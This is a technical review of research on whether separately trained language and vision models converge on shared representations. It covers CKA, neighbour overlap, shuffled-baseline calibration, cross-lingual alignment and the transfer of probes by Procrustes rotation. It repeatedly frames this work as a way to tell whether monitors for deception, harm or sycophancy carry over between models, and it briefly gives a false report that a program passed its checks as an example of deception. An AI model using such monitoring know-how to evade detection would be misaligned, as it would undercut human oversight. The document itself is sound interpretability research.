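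Huh and colleagues measured agreement by the share of an input's nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the caption to the language model and the image to the vision model. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score only reached 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

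They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also propose what the models converge on, which is a record of what tends to occur together. For two observations a and b, such as two words, the pointwise mutual information is

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

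where P(a, b) is the chance of finding both close together. If "forged" and "signature" each appear in one passage in 1,000 and appear together in one in 10,000, they occur together 100 times as often as chance predicts, and their PMI is log 100, or about 4.6. For unrelated words it is 0.

Huh and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a model trained to tell observations that occur together from those that don't will learn vectors whose inner products equal the observations' pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant. If every event had exactly one description and one image, descriptions would occur together as often as the matching images, so a text model and an image model would learn the same similarities. The researchers partially checked this with colours, and found that co-occurrence in text and in images both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people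 perceive.

This explanation doesn't settle whether models share concepts or word patterns, because co-occurrence statistics reflect both. Two models that had learned only which words appear near "lied" could agree closely, although neither could tell that Mara's story about the missing ledger was a lie. But a model can predict a liar's next words more easily if it tracks what the liar knows, so the same statistics could also lead models to learn a concept of lying.

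The proof applies least to abstract concepts. Huh and colleagues point out that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and write that abstract concepts will need a more nuanced version of the hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that measures based on covariance can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, if a unit is active for both dogs and fur, these measures can't determine whether it represents dogs, fur or either one.

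### Two measures that can disagree

The measure that Huh and colleagues used is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap:

overlap = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here n is the number of inputs, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of input i in models A and B. The score depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not on how close they are.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement instead. Put model A's hidden states in the rows of a matrix X and model B's in the rows of Y, then subtract each column's average. Linear CKA is

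CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is equivalent to tabulating the inner product of every two inputs in each model and measuring how well the two tables match. Rotating a model's space or enlarging it evenly doesn't change the score. If each hidden state were a single number, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two models' numbers.

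CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap can disagree. Suppose two models each place four sentences about banking and four about football on a line. Model A places the banking sentences at 8, 9, 11 and 12, and model B places the same sentences at 8, 11, 9 and 12. Each model places the football sentences in the same pattern as its banking sentences, but 20 units higher. CKA is 0.98, because both models separate the two topics in the same way. But no sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for k = 1 is 0. If the first two sentences on each topic are lies and the last two are honest, model A puts lies next to lies, while model B puts each lie next to an honest sentence.

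Nearest-neighbour overlap can also be high when CKA is low. Suppose four pairs of sentences, with the members of each pair 1 unit apart. Model A places the pairs at 0, 10, 20 and 30, and model B places them at 10, 30, 0 and 20. Each sentence's nearest neighbour is the other member of its pair in both models, so the overlap is 1, but CKA is almost exactly 0.

The overlap also depends on k. In the first example, it rises from 0 to 1 if k is 3, because each sentence's three nearest neighbours are then the others on its topic.

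### How large models get high scores by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA can be high for models that have nothing in common. A hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, while a comparison may use only about 1,000 inputs. In so many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each input resembles only itself. Both models' tables of inner products then have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, which CKA counts as a match. For unrelated vectors of width d, compared on n inputs, the score grows roughly in proportion to d/n. In the comparison of language and vision models, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

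With a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the vectors get wider, whatever the models' true similarity. When researchers fed the same inputs to random networks unrelated to one another, CKA still increased with width.

Depth also inflates scores, because researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond. They often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. For two 26-layer models, that means 676 comparisons. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 676 would be about three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which weakens the effect, but a deeper model still provides more layer pairs and so more chances of a high score. Large models tend to be both wide and deep, so raw scores can rise with model size even if the models' representations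 are not converging.

Measures differ in how much width affects them:

| Measure | What it compares | Score for unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Inner products between all inputs | Rises roughly with d/n |
| RSA | The ranking of all distances | Stays near 0 |
| SVCCA | Weighted sums of the main directions | Hardly changes with width |
| Neighbour overlap | Which k inputs are nearest | k/(n − 1) at any width |

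With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01. SVCCA scores still depend on the number of points. In the study by Lan and colleagues, shuffled scores were higher for the smaller concept groups. Their main SVCCA result came from one pair of layers among many, but the shuffled average for that pair was close to 0, so picking the best layers probably explains little of that result.

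### Calibrating a score with shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure and needs no formula for the bias:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in model B, so that A's vector for one caption is now compared with B's vector for a random image. Use the same shuffle for all of B's layers.
3. Recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and again keep the highest. This score benefits from width and from the choice of layers just as the real one does, but the inputs no longer correspond.
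4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one and take the score 95% of the way up the list as the threshold τ.
5. Rescale the real score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

s_calibrated = max[ (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ]

A raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.33 if the threshold is 0.10, but 0.08 if the threshold is 0.35. Shuffling has to come before the choice of layers, because the scores were still inflated when the researchers calibrated each pair of layers separately and then picked the best pair.

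Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the language model's ability. For linear CKA, the correlation fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. For a version of CKA that already corrects for small samples, it fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For neighbour overlap, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. They conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on a common overall geometry, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

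Calibration mainly weakened the evidence that overall similarity increases as models improve. That trend did not vanish on every measure, since a correlation of 0.45 is considerable. All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure.

### Which inputs are related and how far apart they are

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways, so when their results differ, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. CKA compares all inputs, while overlap compares only close ones. CKA also depends on the numerical similarities between inputs, which overlap ignores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026), a reply to Gröger and colleagues, reports an experiment that varied these two properties separately.

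They needed a measure that covers the whole set of inputs but ignores distances. For this they used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the smallest total length. Their score is the share of links that the trees of two models have in common. They also made stricter versions of this score and of neighbour overlap, in which a shared link counts for less if the models disagree about its length:

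w = exp( −|log D_A − log D_B| / t )

D_A and D_B are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models, and t sets the tolerance. With t = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the credit for a link to 0.39.

The researchers used 204 pairs of language and vision models, the same number of Wikipedia images and the same calibration. Tree overlap increased with model capability much as neighbour overlap did, and the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968. Requiring similar lengths lowered both scores. At t = 0.1, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap 35%, and at t = 0.01 each kept about 6%. Some decline was inevitable because a stricter rule can only remove credit. The increase with capability also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but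 much less on how far apart those inputs are.

The global part of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. When no two distances are equal, the link between an input and its nearest neighbour belongs to the minimum spanning tree. More than half of the tree therefore consists of nearest-neighbour links, so two models with high neighbour overlap will tend to have high tree overlap too. The researchers acknowledge that individual links can be short and that other kinds of global structure may behave differently. The finding about distances is more secure, because it comes from comparing the same links with and without their lengths.

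Even the local agreement may be fairly coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are about 1% of the set, and in such a small set the nearest caption may be only loosely related to the one being tested. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among 15 million image-caption pairs, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photo of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption naming the same make. When the researchers kept k at 1% of the set as the set grew, agreement was stable. They therefore argue that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found is agreement about broad categories.

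As the set grew, agreement fell much less between two models that had learned from the same kind of input. The steep drop may therefore apply more to comparisons between image and text models than to comparisons between two language models, which both learn from text.

### Agreement between language models at different scales

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models with one another. Eight are encoders such as BERT, which process a whole sentence at once, two are versions of GPT-2, and six are newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers took 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections and averaged each sentence's hidden states in the next-to-last layer.

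Their method, neighbourhood-weighted RSA, ranks the distances between all pairs of sentences as ordinary RSA does, but can restrict the correlation to nearby pairs. A pair counts if either sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in at least one of the two models. The average score was about 0.10 when k was 50, or 0.5% of the sentences, and about 0.31 when k was 20%. Ordinary RSA, which uses every pair, gave about 0.53.

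The method doesn't force scores to rise in this way. In one of the paper's artificial examples, two models arrange the points within each group identically but place the groups differently, and the local score is 1.00 while the overall score is 0.14. In another, the models place the groups similarly but arrange the points within them differently, and the local score is −0.16 while the overall score is 0.93.

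Two unrelated models would score below 0 on this measure. A pair of sentences chosen for being close in model A will usually be an ordinary distance apart in model B, and vice versa. Among the chosen pairs, those that are closer in one model therefore tend to be farther apart in the other. For very small neighbourhoods, the correlation would be roughly −0.6. Wu and Khosla report no shuffled baseline for these scores, but 0.10 is probably well above what unrelated models would get, and part of the gap between 0.10 and 0.53 comes from the way the measure selects pairs.

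A second version of their measure avoids this problem by including every pair and giving each one a weight that falls smoothly with its distance in both models. Unrelated models would then score about 0. Agreement was again much lower when nearby pairs dominated, so the selection of pairs can't explain the whole gap. But nearby pairs also cover a narrow range of distances, and noise lowers a correlation more when the range is narrow. Models probably agree less about similar sentences than about dissimilar ones, but the true difference may be smaller than the gap between the two numbers.

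This finding is compatible with that of Gröger and colleagues, who found that convergence survives locally and mostly disappears globally. They examined how agreement changes as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla compared local with global agreement within the same pairs of models. Suppose two weak models score 0.05 locally and 0.50 globally, while two strong models score 0.15 locally and 0.50 globally. Only local agreement increases with capability, yet it is lower than global agreement in both pairs. The measures also differ, since a sentence can have the same neighbours in two models even if the distances to those neighbours are ranked differently.

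### Broad agreement and fine distinctions

Sentences sampled from the web differ mostly in topic, so a high overall score on them mainly shows that two models separate topics similarly. Detecting deception requires finer distinctions. A true report that a program passed its checks and a false one may use the same words, and even if they don't, they will usually be much closer to each other than to a recipe or a football result. Models differ most in the relative distances between such close neighbours.

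CKA is especially insensitive to small differences. Suppose that topic accounts for 99% of the variance in each model's hidden states and honesty for the remaining 1%, each along a single direction. If the two models match perfectly on topic and not at all on honesty, CKA with plenty of inputs is

0.99² / (0.99² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.9999

If the two models instead match on honesty and not at all on topic, their CKA is about 0.0001. A probe for honesty might then transfer perfectly between them despite almost no measured similarity.

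The local agreement score averages over every distinction between similar sentences, including tense, length, names and style, so a low score is not evidence that models lack a shared feature for deception. Two models could disagree about most of these distinctions and still represent deception in the same way. To study one concept, a researcher has to vary that concept in the inputs. Wu and Khosla come closer to this by also testing altered sentences.

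### Why an ordinary shuffle leaves the frequency confound

Two models can beat an ordinary shuffled baseline just because both separate common words from rare ones. Suppose 1,000 words fall into ten frequency bands of 100 words each, and both models keep each band together but arrange the words within it at random. A word's ten nearest neighbours then come from the 99 other words in its band, and the two models will share about 10/99 of them, or 0.10. The shuffle mixes the bands, so the baseline is only 10/999, or 0.01. Calibration would therefore subtract little, and the agreement would still look highly significant, though the models have in common only that they group words by frequency. For comparison, the highest score between language and vision models in the original study was 0.16.

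Gröger and colleagues state that their statistical guarantee requires the inputs to be interchangeable if the models are unrelated, an assumption that fails here. They recommend restricted shuffles that preserve any grouping among the inputs. Shuffling only within frequency bands would do this, and in the example it would raise the baseline to 0.10 and lower the calibrated score to about 0.

The problem could also affect comparisons of text with images. Common things tend to have common names, so a language model that separates frequent words from rare ones may agree with a vision model that separates familiar objects from unusual ones. Neither Gröger and colleagues nor You and colleagues restricted their shuffles by frequency in these comparisons, so some of the agreement that remained after calibration may reflect how common the words and objects are.

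## Testing whether agreement follows words or meaning

In ordinary text, words and meaning change together. A recipe and a football report differ in both, so if two models place them far apart, their agreement could reflect either difference. Researchers have tried to separate the two by altering sentences in controlled ways and by comparing models that share no vocabulary. Testing for an abstract feature involves rewording a text and changing its meaning, and together these experiments do both. Most of them examine whole hidden states, so they measure overall agreement between models, not agreement on any single feature.

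### Changing the meaning for one model

Besides comparing near and distant sentences, Wu and Khosla used their 16 models for a test they call counterfactual RSA. One model reads an original sentence, such as "The president advised the doctor." The other reads a version with a changed meaning and mostly the same words, such as "The doctor advised the president." The test has four steps:

1. Model A reads a set of original sentences, and the researchers measure the distance between every two of them. One of these is the distance from "The boy kicked the ball" to "The president advised the doctor."
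2. Model B reads the originals and the altered versions. The researchers measure the distance from each original to the altered version of every other sentence, for example from "The boy kicked the ball" to "The doctor advised the president."
3. They compute the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. If g(xⱼ) is the altered version of sentence xⱼ, the score is the correlation of d_A(xᵢ, xⱼ) with d_B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ)) over all i ≠ j. They leave out the distance from a sentence to its own altered version, because the corresponding distance in A is always 0.
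4. They subtract this score from the ordinary RSA score, for which both models read the originals. A large drop means that the agreement depended on something the alteration changed.

Wu and Khosla tested four kinds of change, with 750 sentence pairs for each. Event-role changes swap who does what to whom, as in the example. Syntax changes rearrange a clause within a sentence, discourse changes reverse the order of two sentences, and logical changes alter negation and polarity. The first three kinds barely lowered the score, while logical changes cut it from 0.43 to 0.18. When Wu and Khosla fitted two types of alignment map on the original sentences and applied the maps unchanged to the altered ones, negation again had by far the largest effect.

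They conclude that agreement on the first three kinds of item rests largely on shared words. But two of the three are weaker tests than they look. The published syntax example changes "which athlete the team had recruited" to "which team the athlete had joined", which describes nearly the same event. The discourse example reverses "The boy kicked the ball" and "The ball rolled away", and most readers would probably still picture the same scene. If an alteration hardly changes the meaning, we would expect agreement to drop only slightly, even between models that agree about meaning.

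Swapping event roles changes a sentence's meaning, but the small drop in agreement shows only that roles contribute little to the overall score, not that the models ignore them. Suppose unrelated sentences in model B are between 0.6 and 1.0 apart, and swapping the roles moves a sentence by only 0.05. Its distance to any other sentence can then change by at most 0.05, so the ranking by distance stays nearly the same. The score would hardly change even if both models represented the roles perfectly, along matching directions.

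The drop for negation is much larger, but the negation items also change the words. In the published example, "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" becomes "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel." Two models that share only a feature for words like "nobody", "no" and "not" would agree less after this change.

Even a modest shared effect of negation could explain the whole fall in correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Suppose half of the original sentences are negated. Two negated sentences start out slightly closer because both contain negation, then become slightly farther apart when one of them loses it. Negation then lowers the correlation by about as much as it raised it before, so a contribution of 0.125 to the original score would be enough.

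Wu and Khosla answer this by repeating the test at every layer. The drop was smallest in the first layer, grew through the middle of the network and shrank again towards the output. They take the growth as a sign that the models respond to more than the difference in words. This is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, because a Transformer copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. With each layer, more of the tokens after "nobody" may contain information about that word, which would enlarge the drop even if neither model represented what the negation applied to.

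They acknowledge that their changes may alter several properties at once. A cleaner test would compare sentences that have the same words but the negation in a different place, such as "The man who is not smiling is riding" and "The man who is smiling is not riding."

### Paraphrases, scrambled sentences and invented words

For the other half of the test, Wu and Khosla had a language model write 750 everyday sentences and a paraphrase of each. Another language model checked that the meaning stayed the same. When one of the two models being compared read the originals and the other read the paraphrases, agreement fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. When the other model instead read the original words in random order, agreement fell to 0.22.

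A scrambled sentence keeps every word of the original, while a paraphrase replaces some of them. In the first layer, scrambled sentences agreed with the originals nearly as well as the originals did with each other, and better than the paraphrases did. The paraphrases overtook the scrambled sentences within the early layers, which is the study's best evidence that deeper layers agree about more than which words are present.

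This is weaker evidence that the models agree about abstract concepts. A paraphrase of a sentence about a train journey will usually still mention trains or stations, so agreement about topics, or about families of related words, would survive paraphrasing. Scrambling removes meaning, but it also produces text unlike almost anything the models read in training, and that alone may shift their hidden states.

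Another experiment gave both models the same altered text, this time based on 750 sentences written by people. Some versions replaced the content words with invented ones of similar length and spelling, giving sentences like "The prosilent adgised the dactor." Others kept only the content words, real or invented, in random order. The scores from the two experiments were as follows:

| Altered text | One model reads it | Both models read it |
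|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 0.44 | – |
| Scrambled sentences | 0.22 | – |
| Lists of real words | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Sentences of invented words | – | 0.34 |
| Lists of invented words | – | 0.31 |

Word lists scored 0.21 when only one model received them and 0.38 when both did. The two experiments used different sentences, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the large gap suggests that the models represent lists fairly similarly to each other, while each represents a list quite differently from a sentence. That difference probably also explains part of the fall to 0.22 for scrambled sentences.

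Agreement was highest when both models read the same natural sentences, and fell to about 0.48 when an invented word replaced a single noun, verb or adjective. Removing either sentence structure or word meaning lowered it further, so both contribute. But two models still scored 0.31 on lists of invented words that had neither. RSA between unrelated models would be about 0, so this agreement is real even though the text means nothing. It likely comes from the length of the lists and the spelling of the invented words, which resembles that of the originals.

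Agreement on meaningless text (0.31) is about two thirds of agreement on real sentences (0.48). Models may rely on different information when a text makes sense, so the ratio doesn't show that only a third of the agreement on real sentences comes from meaning. Meaningless text is still a useful baseline for claims about shared concepts, and is much harder to beat than shuffled inputs.

Wu and Khosla also measured agreement within groups of 50 sentences that shared one property, using 150 groups of each type. When the sentences had the same meaning but different wording, RSA averaged 0.50, slightly more than the 0.48 for unrelated sentences. Since meaning hardly varied within these groups, the models must mostly have agreed about differences in wording and form. When the sentences shared a grammatical form but differed in words and meaning, agreement was only 0.33, the lowest of any type.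 Surface form therefore probably contributes a good deal to agreement on ordinary text, even in late layers.

### Comparing models trained on different languages

Comparing models trained on different languages removes most of the vocabulary they could share. For example, a model trained only on Japanese can't have learned a detector for the English word "lie". The Goldfish models suit this comparison because each is a small model trained on text in just one of 350 languages, with its own vocabulary.

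In *Linguistic Universals*, Zhou and Salhan (2025) proposed a study of SAE features in these models, but their extended abstract contains no results. They planned to train a dictionary on every layer of each model, run translated sentences through the models, and pair features whose activity rises and falls on the same sentences. Comparing activity by sentence avoids the bias towards lexical features that comes with pairing token by token. They planned to call a group of matched features universal if it covered at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the languages.

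The researchers expected to find features for punctuation, numerals and structural delimiters in every model. Translation preserves these, along with many names, so even a high share of matches would not have shown that the models share concepts. One planned baseline, which shuffles the order of the features before pairing them, would have had no effect because the pairing doesn't depend on their order. A second baseline, which shuffles the sentences, would have been informative.

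A later study, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026), compared hidden states instead of features. It used Goldfish models for nine languages, each trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text. In samples of the training text for the eight languages other than English, at most 0.1% of lines were identifiably English. On one set of translated sentences, CKA at the last layer averaged 0.78 across the 36 pairs of languages, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were mismatched. Five larger models from different research groups, each for a different language, averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for mismatched sentences.

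Shared spelling can't explain these scores, except through names, numerals and punctuation. However, two models could agree about topics with only detectors for words and their translations. Word frequency could also raise the scores, because a common word usually has a common translation.

Agreement was also higher between languages with similar grammar, at 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Across the 36 pairs, the rank correlation between agreement and grammatical distance was −0.64. This suggests that agreement partly reflects sentence structure, though related languages also tend to have more similar training texts.

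#### Rotating one model's hidden states into another's

Zhou and colleagues next fitted an alignment map for each pair of languages. With model A's hidden states in the rows of X and model B's hidden states for the translations in the same rows of Y, they looked for the rotation W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

The condition on W allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. The map was fitted on about 4,000 pairs of sentences and tested on about 1,000 others. After the rotation, the nearest hidden state in model B belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. Maps that could also stretch the space had smaller errors but found the correct translation less often, about 81% of the time.

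Picking out one translation from 1,000 sentences requires more detail than a general topic, although names and numbers may help. The error remaining after the rotation was still 79% to 93% as large as the target hidden states in a middle layer, for English paired with each of four other languages. Most of this error lay outside the directions in which those hidden states vary most, so the rotation captures their main structure but could miss a concept that accounts for little of the variance.

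The last experiment tested whether the second model could use the information the rotation carried over. For example, the English model reads "The capital of France is", and the researchers record its hidden states at "France". They rotate these states and insert them into the German model as it reads a German sentence about another country's capital, replacing its own hidden states for that country. If the rotated states identify France, the German model should become more likely to answer "Paris".

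Across five target languages, the probability of the inserted country's capital rose in 66% to 85% of 870 combinations. Inserting the target model's own hidden states for that country raised it in 76% to 98%, and random vectors with similar statistics raised it in about half. These figures include any rise, however small, so they don't show how often the German model would have answered "Paris". The researchers also used the results to choose the first layer to replace for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the figure for German was 80% instead of 85%. The same rotations also beat random vectors on other relations, such as between a city and its country.

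An earlier conference abstract, *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, reported that moving hidden states between Goldfish models could steer predictions without a fitted map. Zhou and colleagues, however, found that unrotated hidden states did worse than random ones. The Zhou result is easier to explain, since nothing in separate training makes models use the same coordinates.

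The transfer of countries is good evidence that separate models can share content without sharing words. Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotations on averages over whole sentences, but the same rotations also worked for single words in a different task. However, a country has a standard name in every language, so "France" and "Frankreich" could be matching keywords in two vocabularies. The experiments didn't test any concept like deception, which has no such standard name.

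### Features shared across languages inside one model

Other studies look for features that a single multilingual model uses in several languages. These studies are good tests of whether a feature is tied to particular words, but they are weaker evidence for universality, which is a claim about separately trained models. In a multilingual model, the same weights process every language, so reusing a feature saves space. The languages also share one vocabulary, in which digits, names and loanwords may be identical tokens, and the training text may include translations. Zhou and Salhan point out that shared vocabulary and weights help align languages inside such models. A second model could also share features across languages but divide the concepts differently, for instance by using separate features for plural nouns and plural verbs where the first model has a single feature for plurals.

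#### Number, gender and tense

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B in 23 languages. They trained a dictionary of features on a middle layer of each model and a separate probe for each combination of language and grammatical property. Then they estimated which 32 features most influenced each probe and compared the lists across languages.

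Two languages' lists shared up to 50% of the features that appeared on either list, or about 21 features for two lists of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages, the probes' average performance in Llama fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features had almost the same effect, lowering performance to 64%.

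The researchers also changed the activity of one feature at a time while Llama translated sentences. A single feature was often enough to make the translation plural instead of singular, or past instead of present, usually without changing other grammatical properties. This is better evidence than the overlap, because a feature that only detected plural endings probably wouldn't produce correct plurals in several languages. But for some properties one feature wasn't enough. The researchers also had to adjust the strength of the change for each property and language, and some attempts produced nonsense.

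These features are abstract in that they don't depend on one language's words. But a plural noun or a past-tense verb often has a visible ending, whereas a lie may contain nothing that marks it as a lie. The study found similar amounts of sharing across languages in Llama and Aya, but it didn't match one model's features to the other's.

#### Informal language

*A Universal Vibe?* (Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein, 2026), a study of slang, comes closer to the test that keeps the word and changes the meaning. Kialy and colleagues collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian that use the same word in either a literal or a slang sense. For example, "fire" can refer to a burning building or describe a very good film. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, they measured how much more often each of 131,072 SAE features was active on the word in its slang sense than in its literal sense, and listed the top 100 features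 for each language.

Nine features appeared on all three lists in an earlier layer and ten in a later one. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, an average of 0.74 features appeared on all three lists and the maximum was 7, so the overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, most features, about 210 in each layer, appeared on only one list.

Kialy and colleagues then averaged the directions of the ten shared features and added the result to the model's hidden states as it generated text. The text became less formal as they increased the strength of this addition, both in the three original languages and in six others, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic. The correlation between strength and formality ranged from −0.33 to −0.51. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality, and its ratings correlated at 0.62 with human ratings, which covered four languages.

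A detector for the word "fire" could not have passed this test, but a detector for casual vocabulary might have. In one slang example, "My car's got fresh 20's, they look sick!", the word "fresh" is also informal, and the hidden state at "sick" contains information from earlier words. The researchers point out that the two senses also often differ in topic and emotion. About half of the shared features promoted informal words such as "dudes" and "vibes", mostly in English, and about 10% of the steered texts switched language, usually to English. The researchers therefore suggest that the features may partly form a hub centred on English. They studied only one model, so the result doesn't show that other models have the same features.

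The amount of sharing a study finds may also depend on which layers it examines. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, identified 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that were each mainly active in one of 15 languages. Most were in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. The study counted only features that were active on more than 10% of tokens in some language, so it provides little evidence about rarer concepts. But the results suggest that comparing only late layers could miss some of what a model shares across languages.

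### Whether models learn classes before individual words

If models learned facts about individual frequent words before forming general categories, we might expect word-level features to be more reliable and to match better between models. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested the order of learning by tracking GPT-2 small across 450 training checkpoints.

The researchers compared classes of verbs that take the same preposition. Verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", and verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk", can both come before "to the", but the phrase usually introduces a recipient after a verb of giving and a place after a verb of motion. For each verb, they averaged the model's predictions for the next word over many sentences. They then scored how much the predictions for two verbs differed, with 0 meaning the predictions were identical.

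The model began to distinguish verbs of giving from verbs of motion 50 training steps before it began to distinguish verbs within either class. For a second pair of classes, represented by "speak with" and "spray with", both distinctions appeared at the same time. Differences between individual verbs kept growing until the end of training, long after those between classes had peaked. In two further experiments on grammar, class-level behaviour again appeared as soon as the model distinguished individual examples.

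Jian and Manning also built a baseline that counts which words follow each verb. In this baseline, differences between individual verbs appeared before the classes did. GPT-2 therefore doesn't seem to store facts about each verb separately and generalise afterwards. This counts against the view that categories can only emerge from well-learned individual words.

It is much weaker evidence against the view that frequency determines what models learn first. A class of 35 verbs occurs more often than any one of its members, so a model that learns the most frequent patterns first could easily learn the class before the individual verbs. The counting baseline can't show this effect because it keeps a separate tally for each verb. Jian and Manning leave open how far frequency explains the order in which the model learned different constructions.

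Their measure also can't detect the earliest effect of word frequency, because when a model predicts the same common words after every verb, the difference between any two verbs is 0. So GPT-2 could have learned which words are common before it learned anything about verb classes, which would fit the earlier finding that models learn token frequencies very early in training.

The 50-step lead may also come partly from the statistics. The researchers detected classes with a significance test that combines many pairs of verbs, but they detected differences within a class from a rise in the average, which may take longer to show. For the other pair of classes, the two appeared at the same time, which suggests that the lead isn't general.

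The verb classes are also simpler than the concepts that matter for safety. A model can learn a verb's class from the nouns that typically follow it, whereas recognising a lie may require comparing a statement with what the speaker knows. Jian and Manning measured predictions, not internal features, and repeated the experiment only with different random starts of the same model. Their results make it more plausible that general features form early enough for separate models to share them, but they don't show that such features match across models.

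## Moving probes for harm, truth and sycophancy between models

Researchers can test whether two models share a particular concept by training a probe for it on model A, transferring the probe to model B and checking whether it still works. This is more direct than measuring how much the models agree overall, which is a poor guide to whether they share any one concept.

### Fitting a map between two models

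Probe transfer has three steps:

1. Run labelled text, such as harmful and harmless requests, through model A and train a probe on its hidden states. The simplest probe is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state of the harmful requests minus that of the harmless ones.
2. Run neutral text through both models and fit an alignment map from A's hidden states to B's. This text needs no labels and has nothing to do with the concept.
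3. Use the map to carry the probe's direction into B's space, then score new requests from B's hidden states.

Labels for model B serve only to check the result. Fitting the map on neutral text makes the test stricter, because a map fitted on harmful and harmless requests could learn to line up those two groups even if the models had little else in common.

The map is usually a rotation, fitted the way Zhou and colleagues fitted theirs between models of different languages. Finding the rotation W that minimises ‖XW − Y‖² is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The rows of X and Y are A's and B's hidden states for the same neutral sentences, with each model's average subtracted.

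Rotating X doesn't change its size, so this is the same as maximising the sum of the inner products between A's rotated hidden states and B's. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes XᵀY as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation:

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which gives W = UVᵀ

Leaving out the stretch Σ makes W a pure rotation, possibly with a reflection.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. Three neutral sentences sit at (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in model A, and at (0, 2), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) in model B. XᵀY has rows (0, 6) and (−2, 0). Replacing the two stretches, 6 and 2, with 1 gives a W with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn anticlockwise.

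Now suppose that A places two harmful requests at (3, 1) and (3, −1) and two harmless ones at (1, 1) and (1, −1). A probe with the direction (1, 0) separates them perfectly. B places the same harmful requests at (−1, 3) and (1, 3) and the harmless ones at (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Without the map, the probe gives the harmful pair and the harmless pair the same scores, −1 and 1, so its AUROC on B is 0.5. The quarter turn, which was determined by the neutral sentences alone, changes the probe's direction to (0, 1). The probe then scores both harmful requests 3 and both harmless ones 1, so its AUROC is 1.

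### Why directions fail without a map

Probes moved directly from one model to another can fail even when the models' hidden states are the same size. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The probes performed at chance. They transferred well once the researchers replaced each hidden state with a list of its angles to the hidden states of several hundred reference texts. Rotating a model's space leaves these angles unchanged, so this method doesn't require a fitted map.

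Even two training runs of the same model produce different coordinates. The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* took a dictionary trained on one copy of Pythia and applied it to copies trained with different random seeds. From the second layer on, the dictionary reconstructed their hidden states worse than a constant average would, but a Procrustes rotation fixed this.

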